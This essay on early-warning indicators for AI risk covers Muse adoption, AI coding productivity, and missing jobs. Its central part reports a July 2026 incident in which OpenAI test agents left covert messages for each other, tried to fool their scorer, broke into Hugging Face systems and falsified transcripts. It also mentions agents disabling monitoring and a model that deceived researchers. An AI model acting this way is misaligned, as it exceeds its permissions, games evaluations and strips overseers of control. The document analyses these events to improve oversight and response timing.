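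Many people open an account out of curiosity, so the total number of accounts exaggerates use. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Sizov, 2026) reports that about a quarter of those who set up Muse use it every day, which would be about 2.5 million people. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that just over 3 million people prompted it at least once a week. Spending may be a better sign of how far people rely on an agent. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand was so high that Meta's chief executive got the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits.

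A single total also doesn't show how fast use was growing. Meta could promote Muse to people who already used Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp, so much of the uptake in the first six weeks may have come in a burst at launch.

Further growth depends partly on chips. Meta is building capacity to serve more than a billion people within a few years, about 100 times the October total. If its capacity grew 4.6-fold a year and each user needed as much computing as now, reaching that level would take three years. But Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient, so user numbers could grow much faster than the hardware. A tenfold gain would cut the three years to 18 months.

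### More code, few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It covers three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

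| Measure | Compared with no AI tools | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 4.1 |
| Files changed | 3.9 times | 2.0 |
| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.5 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.3 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 0.6 |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 0.4 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, and releases rose by 30 percent. Developers who adopt AI tools may be entering a busy period, which would inflate these numbers. To guard against this, the study matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers who appear not to use AI today make a poor comparison group because they may be using it privately. As a check, the study applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

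Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, merge it and decide what to release. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, and the data fit a value of 0.25, which means that AI's output is a poor substitute for human effort. For a single stage in which the two count equally, this gives

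output = (½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where a is the amount of AI-written code, h is the human effort spent on it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent if human effort stays the same.

Activity is a good early sign that people have adopted the tools, but a poor guide to how much they produce. Lines of code doubled about 11 times for every doubling in releases, so a forecast of releases based on lines of code would have been far too high. The same caution applies inside AI companies, where OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

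The ratio of activity to output is worth watching separately. It was about 12 to 1 for both autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer, so the newer tools had not eased the bottleneck. The ratio could change quickly if AI also began to do the reviewing, because doubling both inputs in the formula doubles output, however small the earlier gains were. Releases could then rise sharply without any unusual growth in coding activity beforehand.

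Even the number of releases overstates the effect on users. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four large marketplaces in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data cannot show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, so it could miss much of the benefit.

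### Jobs that employers never created

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if earlier growth had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report says most of the missing workers were never hired.

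Layoffs become visible quickly because they happen on a particular date, companies often announce them, and those laid off can claim unemployment benefit within days. Hiring that doesn't happen leaves no such record. Suppose a profession has a million workers, 8 percent leave each year, and employers replace only half of them. Employment falls by about 3,300 a month, or a third of a percent, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. Nobody has been laid off, and the graduates who would have filled the vacancies may take other work or stay at university. The loss appears only when someone compares the headcount with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been.

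Extending the 2005 to 2019 growth path gives an estimate of about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, while the actual number is about 31.9 million. The result is sensitive to the choice of path, because a small annual error accumulates over seven years. If white-collar employment had grown by 214,000 fewer jobs a year than the path implies for reasons unrelated to AI, which is less than 0.7 percent of these jobs, that would account for the whole gap.

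Such reasons include higher interest rates and the unwinding of heavy hiring during the pandemic, both of which the researchers themselves mention. The supply of workers may matter too. *U.S. economy is losing workers due to immigration restrictions, retirements* (Indianapolis Business Journal, 2026) describes a shrinking workforce, which a projection based on the path before 2020 would not include. AI probably did not start the decline, because the best model's time horizon was still under 4 minutes in April 2023, but it could have prolonged the decline.

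Job postings are somewhat better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while the share barely changed across the whole economy. But that average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, and the share had further to fall in industries that hired many beginners during the boom.

Other baselines give different results. Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, compared nine software companies with their own earlier relationship between revenue and staff. By the end of 2025, they employed about 185,000 (16 percent) fewer people than that relationship implied. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations by how much their work appeared in actual use of Claude. They found slower wage growth in the most exposed occupations after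 2023, but no detectable effect on employment. Their data end in 2025, so they could have missed a recent change. They also found the largest wage effects among service workers and none among top earners, which is odd if AI is mainly affecting office jobs.

Poleg also describes workers whose employers could already manage without them but have not yet let them go. If there are many such workers, employment could hold up for years and then drop quickly in a recession, when companies look for savings.

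### The argument from slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's large economic effects will take decades. They divide technological change into three stages, as the law review site Jotwell explains. Developing a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. In their view, most of what generative AI has achieved so far is invention, and diffusion is still distant.

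The paper's main precedent is electrification. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around them, which took decades. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Basis Point Insight column on the paper, mentions the paper's evidence that adoption is particularly slow where mistakes are dangerous, and that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

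In terms of the lead-time formula, they are arguing that the doubling time is long. Suppose AI caused the entire white-collar shortfall of 4.5 percent, and retraining programmes could cope with up to 18 percent (an invented limit). The shortfall could then double twice before reaching that limit. If it doubles every ten years, governments have 20 years, and even employment statistics give ample warning. If it doubles every year, governments have two years, which is little time to set up a national programme.

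The software study supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Reviewing and releasing code is the kind of organisational work they expect to hold AI back, and it did slow AI's effect in the profession that adopted it earliest. Muse is harder for them to explain, but their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguishes instant access to a tool from meaningful integration into people's work. The drop from 10 million accounts to 2.5 million daily users is consistent with that distinction.

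According to a participant in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan has said he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Muse is an obvious candidate for such an assistant. Its daily use suggests that it works well enough for many people, but usage figures do not measure how often it fails or how much supervision it needs.

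*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, questions that paper's assurance that it does not understate AI's impact. The comparison with electrification has a weakness, because an office can try an agent on computers it already owns, without rebuilding anything first. Low use today doesn't show whether adoption will be fast or slow, since a fast S-shaped curve and a slow one both start near zero.

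Their argument is most convincing for effects that require millions of organisations to change. It is much less reassuring about AI research, where a few companies build the models and use them first, or about cyberattacks, where the victim does not have to adopt anything.

### Which measures lead and which lag

Memory shipments and chip sales change before agents affect the wider economy, memory shipments by a year or more. They are vulnerability indicators because they measure how many agents people could run. Daily use of agents and spending through them change later, but they show whether people are using that capacity. Coding activity is a leading indicator of output, though it has to be heavily discounted. Releases and the use of finished products lag behind coding activity.

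Employment lags furthest, but some labour statistics change earlier than others. Employers advertise fewer entry-level jobs before headcount falls, and if they shrink by not replacing people who leave, headcount can fall well before unemployment rises. An agency that wants early notice should therefore track postings by industry and level of experience, and set its baseline in advance so that nobody can later choose one to suit a conclusion.

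AI capacity can grow many times over while people wait for the employment figures. White-collar employment began falling 43 months before the November report. At 3.3-fold a year, the computing power of the world's AI chips grew about 70-fold in that time. Economists still could not say how much of the fall in employment was due to AI.

None of these measures can warn of harm that just a few hundred agents could cause, because the chips to run that many have been in place for years.

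## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and the response to it

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the outside researchers who investigated the attack, calls it far more severe than any earlier publicly documented case of AI agents defying their developers' intentions.

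Years ago, some people expected that the world would act if an AI visibly tried to escape its developers' control. The break-in lets us test that expectation, because we can date the warning signs before it and the responses after it.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had switched off some of the safeguards its public models have. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

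The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate, but some that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

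Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to take part, but others joined despite recognising this. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

The attack began on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not flag suspicious activity until 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in the next day.

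### Signs before the break-in

| Sign | Date in 2026 | Who could see it | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finishes examining internal models | 16 March | METR and the companies | 117 |
| METR publishes its risk report | 19 May | Everyone | 53 |
| A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Late May | Some OpenAI staff | About 45 |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert | 27 June | On-call staff | 14 |
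| OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage | 5 July | Security team | 6 |

The earliest public sign was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it. METR expected this limit to change substantially in the coming months.

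Assuming the AI time horizon doubles every 110 days, METR published its finding about half a doubling before the break-in. The evidence behind the finding was 117 days old by the break-in, or just over one doubling. More than half of that time went to writing private reports, getting the companies to approve what METR could disclose, and preparing the public version. The first known message between the agents dates from 12 May, a week before publication.

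The break-in only partly matches what METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself and knew they were running, though not what they were doing. The motive is a closer match, since the July agents were trying to pass a test. METR's progress report for the spring says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the tasks or appear to, but that METR knew of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

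Like the credit-to-GDP gap, the May finding was a vulnerability indicator. It didn't specify a date or a company, and a reader outside the industry could have done little with it in 53 days. But it did point to a useful precaution, which was to have software read the models' reasoning. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool its monitors concluded that software reading his notes would have caught him almost immediately. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning but did not run it on the July tests.

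OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Still, a day would have been enough time to switch the agents off.

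The warning signs inside OpenAI were more specific than METR's and left more than enough time to act. On 27 June, on-call staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the outage in early July, the security team fixed the faults it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant, although another team had seen an agent using it in late May. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

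By the lead-time formula, the alert of 27 June gave a lead time of two weeks, and stopping a test takes minutes. OpenAI lost the time in reporting and deciding, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did. Whether the staff's decision was unreasonable depends on how often such alerts turn out to be harmless, since a company that abandoned an evaluation at every alert would finish few evaluations.

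OpenAI has since set a rule that staff should pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. A limit this short makes sense because more than 50 agents joined the new message board within a few hours of its first message. A meeting the next morning would have been too late to keep the group small.

### Seven months of responses

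The table measures each step from 11 July. The doublings indicate only how much more capable models became while people were responding.

| Step | Date | Days after the break-in | Doublings of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses its role | 21 July 2026 | 10 | 0.1 |
| OpenAI and METR publish their investigations | 26 August 2026 | 46 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI confirms it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | 79 | 0.7 |
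| Six companies sign the White House accord | 29 September 2026 | 80 | 0.7 |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November 2026 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Deadline to hire outside auditors | 31 December 2026 | 173 | 1.6 |
| Deadline for minimum control standards | 31 January 2027 | 204 | 1.9 |

If the trend holds, time horizons on the last of these dates will be about 3.6 times as long as they were during the break-in.

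METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its role, and spent six days there over three visits. Working this quickly limited what they could cover. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier signs and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The transcripts were so long and numerous that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they say those agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that it disclosed in the text any removal important to the conclusions.

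The accord is a one-page voluntary agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It had no official deadlines for its main goals until 3 December, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that still calls it nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

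California's lawsuit could have more force. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay penalties and give up profits. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the public knew of at most a third of these early warnings. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

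OpenAI's own measures were by far the fastest to take effect. By early December, neither the accord nor the lawsuit had yet forced any company to change anything, and horizons had doubled about 1.3 times since the break-in.

### What the incident caused

The break-in led directly to OpenAI's training pause. Fortune (2026) reports that the company stopped training new models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks is about an eighth of one doubling time. Some work stopped for longer, and OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

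California's lawsuit also centres on the incident. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state's attorney general began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable". Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August in a separate investigation.

It is harder to say how much the break-in delayed Astra, which OpenAI released in September as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's spokesperson said the release slipped by some weeks because everything had paused after the break-in and the company then spent extra time on safety. But on 7 August, in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company gave a different reason. Its tests could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, which would have been a reason for caution even without the break-in.

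The case for a direct link is weaker still for GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor that OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the reported reasons were that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. These findings are about a different model, but the break-in may still have contributed to the cancellation, since OpenAI tightened its alignment requirements afterwards and the same test results might have been good enough in June.

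The White House accord had several causes, and the July break-in probably influenced its timing and contents more than the decision to rely on voluntary commitments. Basu presents the accord as the government's response to a run of AI safety failures, and both Anthropic and Meta had said after the July attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protection against unintended access to systems among the accord's standards, and that term does look like a reaction to such events. But the government was already working on a voluntary approach before the break-in. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) traces a federal framework for reviewing advanced models to an executive order of 2 June, more than five weeks earlier. The audit deadlines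 carry out the accord, so they are more distantly connected to the break-in.

### The fire-alarm debate

Long before there was an incident like this, people in AI safety disagreed about whether warnings make anyone act. Much of the argument goes back to an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, published in 1968 as *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke flowed into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke within six minutes. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. If all three had behaved as they would have alone, the figure would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98 percent. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 percent reported it.

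In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the students in groups had enough evidence, but each saw the others staying calm and did not want to look foolish by panicking. In his view, a fire alarm is useful more because everyone knows it is acceptable to leave when it rings than because it proves there is a fire. He predicts that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can. Even experts close to a breakthrough have often believed it was decades away, so people who wait for an agreed signal will wait too long.

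Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubts that embarrassment explains so much, since a student who sees two calm people may reasonably conclude that the smoke is harmless. People also escape fires without alarms and ignore alarms that ring. She therefore thinks concern about AI can become acceptable gradually, as evidence accumulates and more people speak up, without any single event that prompts everyone to act.

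OpenAI's handling of the June alert bears only a limited resemblance to the smoke-filled room experiment. People in groups mostly failed to report anything in the experiment, while at OpenAI a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff looked into it. Basu also cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that report is correct, somebody had spoken up, and the failure was in how executives responded.

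The public reaction counts partly against Yudkowsky, because it had clearly become respectable to worry about AI agents escaping control. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a state sued, and the president summoned the heads of the largest AI companies. OpenAI also paused some of its work in August, even though Anthropic had insisted days earlier that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The students with calm companions did not react this way, although in this case the danger came from OpenAI's own systems.

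But a fire alarm is supposed to make people leave the building, and Basu sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Yudkowsky's prediction was also about general intelligence. The break-in did not produce agreement about how close that is, and he can fairly say it was an alarm about badly secured tests.

Grace's account fits the politics better. The accord followed incidents at several companies, with investigations and press reports in between, and no single event settled the matter. But gradual persuasion uses up lead time. The one-page voluntary agreement came 80 days, or 0.7 doublings, after the break-in, and agreeing on its deadlines took another 65 days.

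*Will there be warning shots?*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote in 2025 to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a different argument. It argues that alarming accidents may happen but will probably help only people who have already prepared. After the fatal Apollo 1 fire, NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes and fix them. By contrast, COVID-19 drew the whole world's attention to pandemics, yet research that makes viruses more dangerous continued with few new limits.

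Much of the 2026 response relied on tools, laws and plans that were already in place. METR could begin work within eight days because it had spent the spring building a way to examine AI companies from the inside. California sued under existing consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws. OpenAI could extend its monitoring quickly because most of the software already existed. The federal government got a voluntary accord after preparing a voluntary framework.

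The argument is hard to refute, though, because almost anyone who responds well can afterwards be described as prepared. Decisions to stop are a better test, since they depend more on willingness than on preparation. OpenAI paused training and shelved a finished model, losing time and money on both. The paper also predicted that once people had heard of AIs trying to escape, a somewhat more determined attempt would not be news, but the July attack was news for months. The paper was right, at least up to December, that a shock of this size would not lead governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

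### Whether the next one will be visible

Cotra thinks this may be the last clear warning. The agents falsified records to fool an automated scorer, and she believes they could easily have hidden far more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Some evidence already suggests that monitoring is getting harder. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

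If she is right, visible accidents could become rarer while the danger rises, and outsiders might mistake the decline for progress. Her view is one investigator's forecast, and better monitoring could prove it wrong. OpenAI found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack their surroundings in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT product.

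In late August, Cotra thought agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by the end of February 2027. The accord's control standards are due four weeks earlier. METR tentatively plans to repeat its risk assessment in late 2026. If it finishes examining the models on 31 December and takes as long to publish as it did in the spring, its report will come out in early March.

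## Choosing when to act on a weak signal

When a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether it was serious. Two weeks later the answer was obvious, but by then the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Waiting improves the evidence but uses up lead time, so acting in time means accepting weaker evidence and some false alarms. How weak the evidence can be depends mainly on the downsides of acting.

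### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists use a simple rule for decisions such as whether to salt the roads before a possible frost. Let C be the cost of acting, L the loss that acting would avoid, and p the probability of the harm. Acting costs C whatever happens, while doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

p > C/L

If salting costs a town $20,000 and prevents $1 million of accidents on an icy night, the town should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 2 percent. At a chance just over 2 percent, it will salt unnecessarily on about 49 nights out of 50 but still save slightly more than it spends. By the same rule, California's $7 million campaign against Caulerpa needed only a 10 percent chance of preventing $70 million of damage to break even.

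The rule gives little guidance when the possible loss is almost unlimited. If L is human extinction, C/L is close to zero, and the rule seems to require drastic action on any rumour. But drastic action can also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for example by handing the lead to a less careful developer, so one has to compare that chance with the small chance of extinction from not acting.

The rule also assumes that the choice is now or never, but often people can wait and learn more before acting. Suppose that the cost of acting grows in proportion to the problem, as it does when a crew has to clear weeds, and that the truth will be clear after one more doubling. Acting now costs C. Waiting costs 2C, but only if the threat turns out to be real, which has probability p, so the average cost is 2pC. Waiting is cheaper if p is below one half. If it takes k doublings to learn the truth, the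 break-even probability is 1/2^k, which is 12.5 percent for three doublings and about 3 percent for five. This works only if the action can still succeed after the wait. Otherwise, the original rule applies.

### A good detector that is usually wrong

Suppose that one in 200 of a company's test runs is heading for a break-in. A monitoring tool flags 95 percent of those runs and only 5 percent of the harmless ones. Over 20,000 runs, the results look like this:

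| Type of run | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading for a break-in | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,090 alerts, or 8.7 percent, are correct. The tool is a good one, since an alert multiplies the odds of a break-in by 19, but break-ins are very rare to begin with. For half its alerts to be correct, the tool would have to flag only about 0.5 percent of harmless runs. Because financial crises are also rare, only about a third of the signals from the credit-to-GDP gap come before one.

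An 8.7 percent chance of a break-in can still justify action. If a break-in would cost $1 million and stopping the run for a day to investigate would cost $50,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance is above 5 percent, so the staff should stop the run. Abandoning the whole evaluation would cost $200,000, which is worthwhile only above 20 percent, so they should not do that yet.

The day's pause also allows a second check. If that check is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, a second positive result raises the probability to 64 percent, which is enough to abandon the evaluation. A negative result returns it to 0.5 percent, and the run can resume. Two tools that read the same falsified transcript would not be independent. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts follows the same logic, with a small, reversible step first and the more disruptive decision postponed until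 there is better evidence.

### Working back to a trigger

A trigger has to leave enough lead time for the whole response. Setting the lead time equal to the response delay and solving for the visible level gives

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response delay ÷ doubling time)

The table uses METR's original doubling time for AI time horizons and its estimate from November 2026.

| Response delay | Trigger at a 7-month doubling time | Trigger at a 3.6-month doubling time |
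|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% of the dangerous level | 56% |
| 6 months | 55% | 31% |
| 12 months | 30% | 10% |
| 18 months | 17% | 3% |

A planner with a 12-month delay who relied on the old trend would set the trigger at 30 percent of the dangerous level. At the new pace, the process reaches the dangerous level about six months after the trigger. The response arrives almost six months late, when the process has reached three times that level.

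If the danger began at a time horizon of 270 hours (an invented figure), the old trend would put the 12-month trigger at 82 hours. The new trend would put it at 27 hours, the longest horizon METR reported for public models in November.

Preparation allows a higher trigger. Drafting an order, hiring evaluators and agreeing who decides are less disruptive than halting a model. If these steps cut the delay from 12 months to 6, the trigger can rise from 10 to 31 percent of the dangerous level, where the signal is stronger and false alarms should be rarer.

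The formula only makes sense for a quantity that has a true zero and doubles at a steady rate. Infected people, hectares and hours can qualify, but test scores do not. If danger begins at a score of 90 percent, a trigger at a tenth of that score would be 9 percent, which is very early. If the odds of success double steadily instead, the trigger should be a tenth of the odds. A score of 90 percent means odds of 9 to 1, and a tenth of that is 0.9 to 1, or a score of about 47 percent. Time horizons are a better scale than scores, but they are imperfect because some doublings seem to take much less progress than others.

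Accelerating growth calls for an earlier trigger. In the earlier example, where oversight fails once progress reaches ten times its original speed, a response that takes nine months has to start at 1.8 times the original speed. If the speed doubled steadily every ten months, the response could start at 5.4 times.

### Anthropic's buffer and its pause commitment

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If the company's models became too capable for the safeguards at their level, it would pause training or delay release. One trigger for the third level was a 50 percent success rate on tasks testing for early signs that a model could copy itself.

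Anthropic called for a sixfold safety buffer so that its tests would show warning signs before a model reached the next level. The buffer was measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. The current version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration. At that rate a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months, and at twice the pace it lasts five. If the company retests after each fourfold increase, a model that narrowly passes one test can come within a factor of 1.5 of the threshold before the next, which leaves about two months at the ninefold rate.

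Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. It also began allowing six months of post-training improvements between full assessments, up from three, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to develop better tests. The self-replication trigger became a checkpoint for further testing, since the company no longer thought those abilities required the third level's safeguards. By its own later judgement, it had set that trigger too low. A critic could say that it raised the trigger as its models approached it, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the change corrected a mistake or avoided a commitment.

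*Responsible Scaling*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggested a much wider gap, with the threshold for the third level at a hundredth of the risk that defines the fourth, measured before safeguards. Risk would have to double 6.6 times to cross that gap. This would take about two years if risk doubled every 3.6 months, as time horizons do, but nobody has shown that it grows that fast.

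In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic (2026) explains that capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies might have settled the question, but they used up the lead time, because stronger models were available by the time they finished.

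Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company would let the least careful ones set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. A lone pause does gain little time. If a competitor is three months behind, pausing delays the first dangerous model by about three months at most. But three months can be useful if the company works on safeguards in that time, and a promise that depends on competitors is easier to escape.

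Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises delays when it has a clear lead or when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The change also matters beyond Anthropic because, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, such frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

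Anthropic's remaining threshold for automated AI research, a doubled rate of progress, no longer leads automatically to a pause. If the company concludes that it has crossed the threshold and heavily redacts its public risk report, it must at least give an outside reviewer the full version. In July 2026 it clarified that the threshold does not count as crossed if AI's help merely offsets a slowdown from other causes. An outside review burdens the company much less than a pause, so under the cost-loss rule it could start much earlier. Anthropic says in the policy that adding earlier thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible.

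OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. OpenAI handled ambiguity differently in August, when it slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Requiring the company to rule out a danger, rather than confirm it, makes the company act earlier without anyone having to choose a new threshold.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

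A law could bind all American developers at once, which would address Anthropic's objection at least within the United States. Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026. Targeted News Service dates the discussion draft to 2 December.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge one bill the strongest of three serious proposals in Congress. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model's release. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow. Slower growth means a longer doubling time, which lengthens the whole lead time in proportion.

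Most of the measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress had passed it on the day the draft came out, those measures would have started in June 2028. On METR's trend, the best public time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so by then it would have grown 32-fold, from 27 hours to about 860, or five months of full-time work. At that rate, a safeguard that takes 18 months to start has to become law when capability is at 3 percent of the dangerous level if it is to be in force by the time capability reaches that level.

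The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would set a faster timetable, with federal testing set up within 90 days, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). At METR's latest rate, horizons grow about 1.8-fold in that time. But a regulator that opens before it has staff may not achieve much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a framework proposed by OpenAI, under which CAISI must test models before release but cannot block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so the requirement's strength depends on the agency's capacity to keep up.

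The SAFE AI Act would make one exception to the long wait by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. However, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this as a power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and by the time a danger is immediate, most of the lead time has gone.

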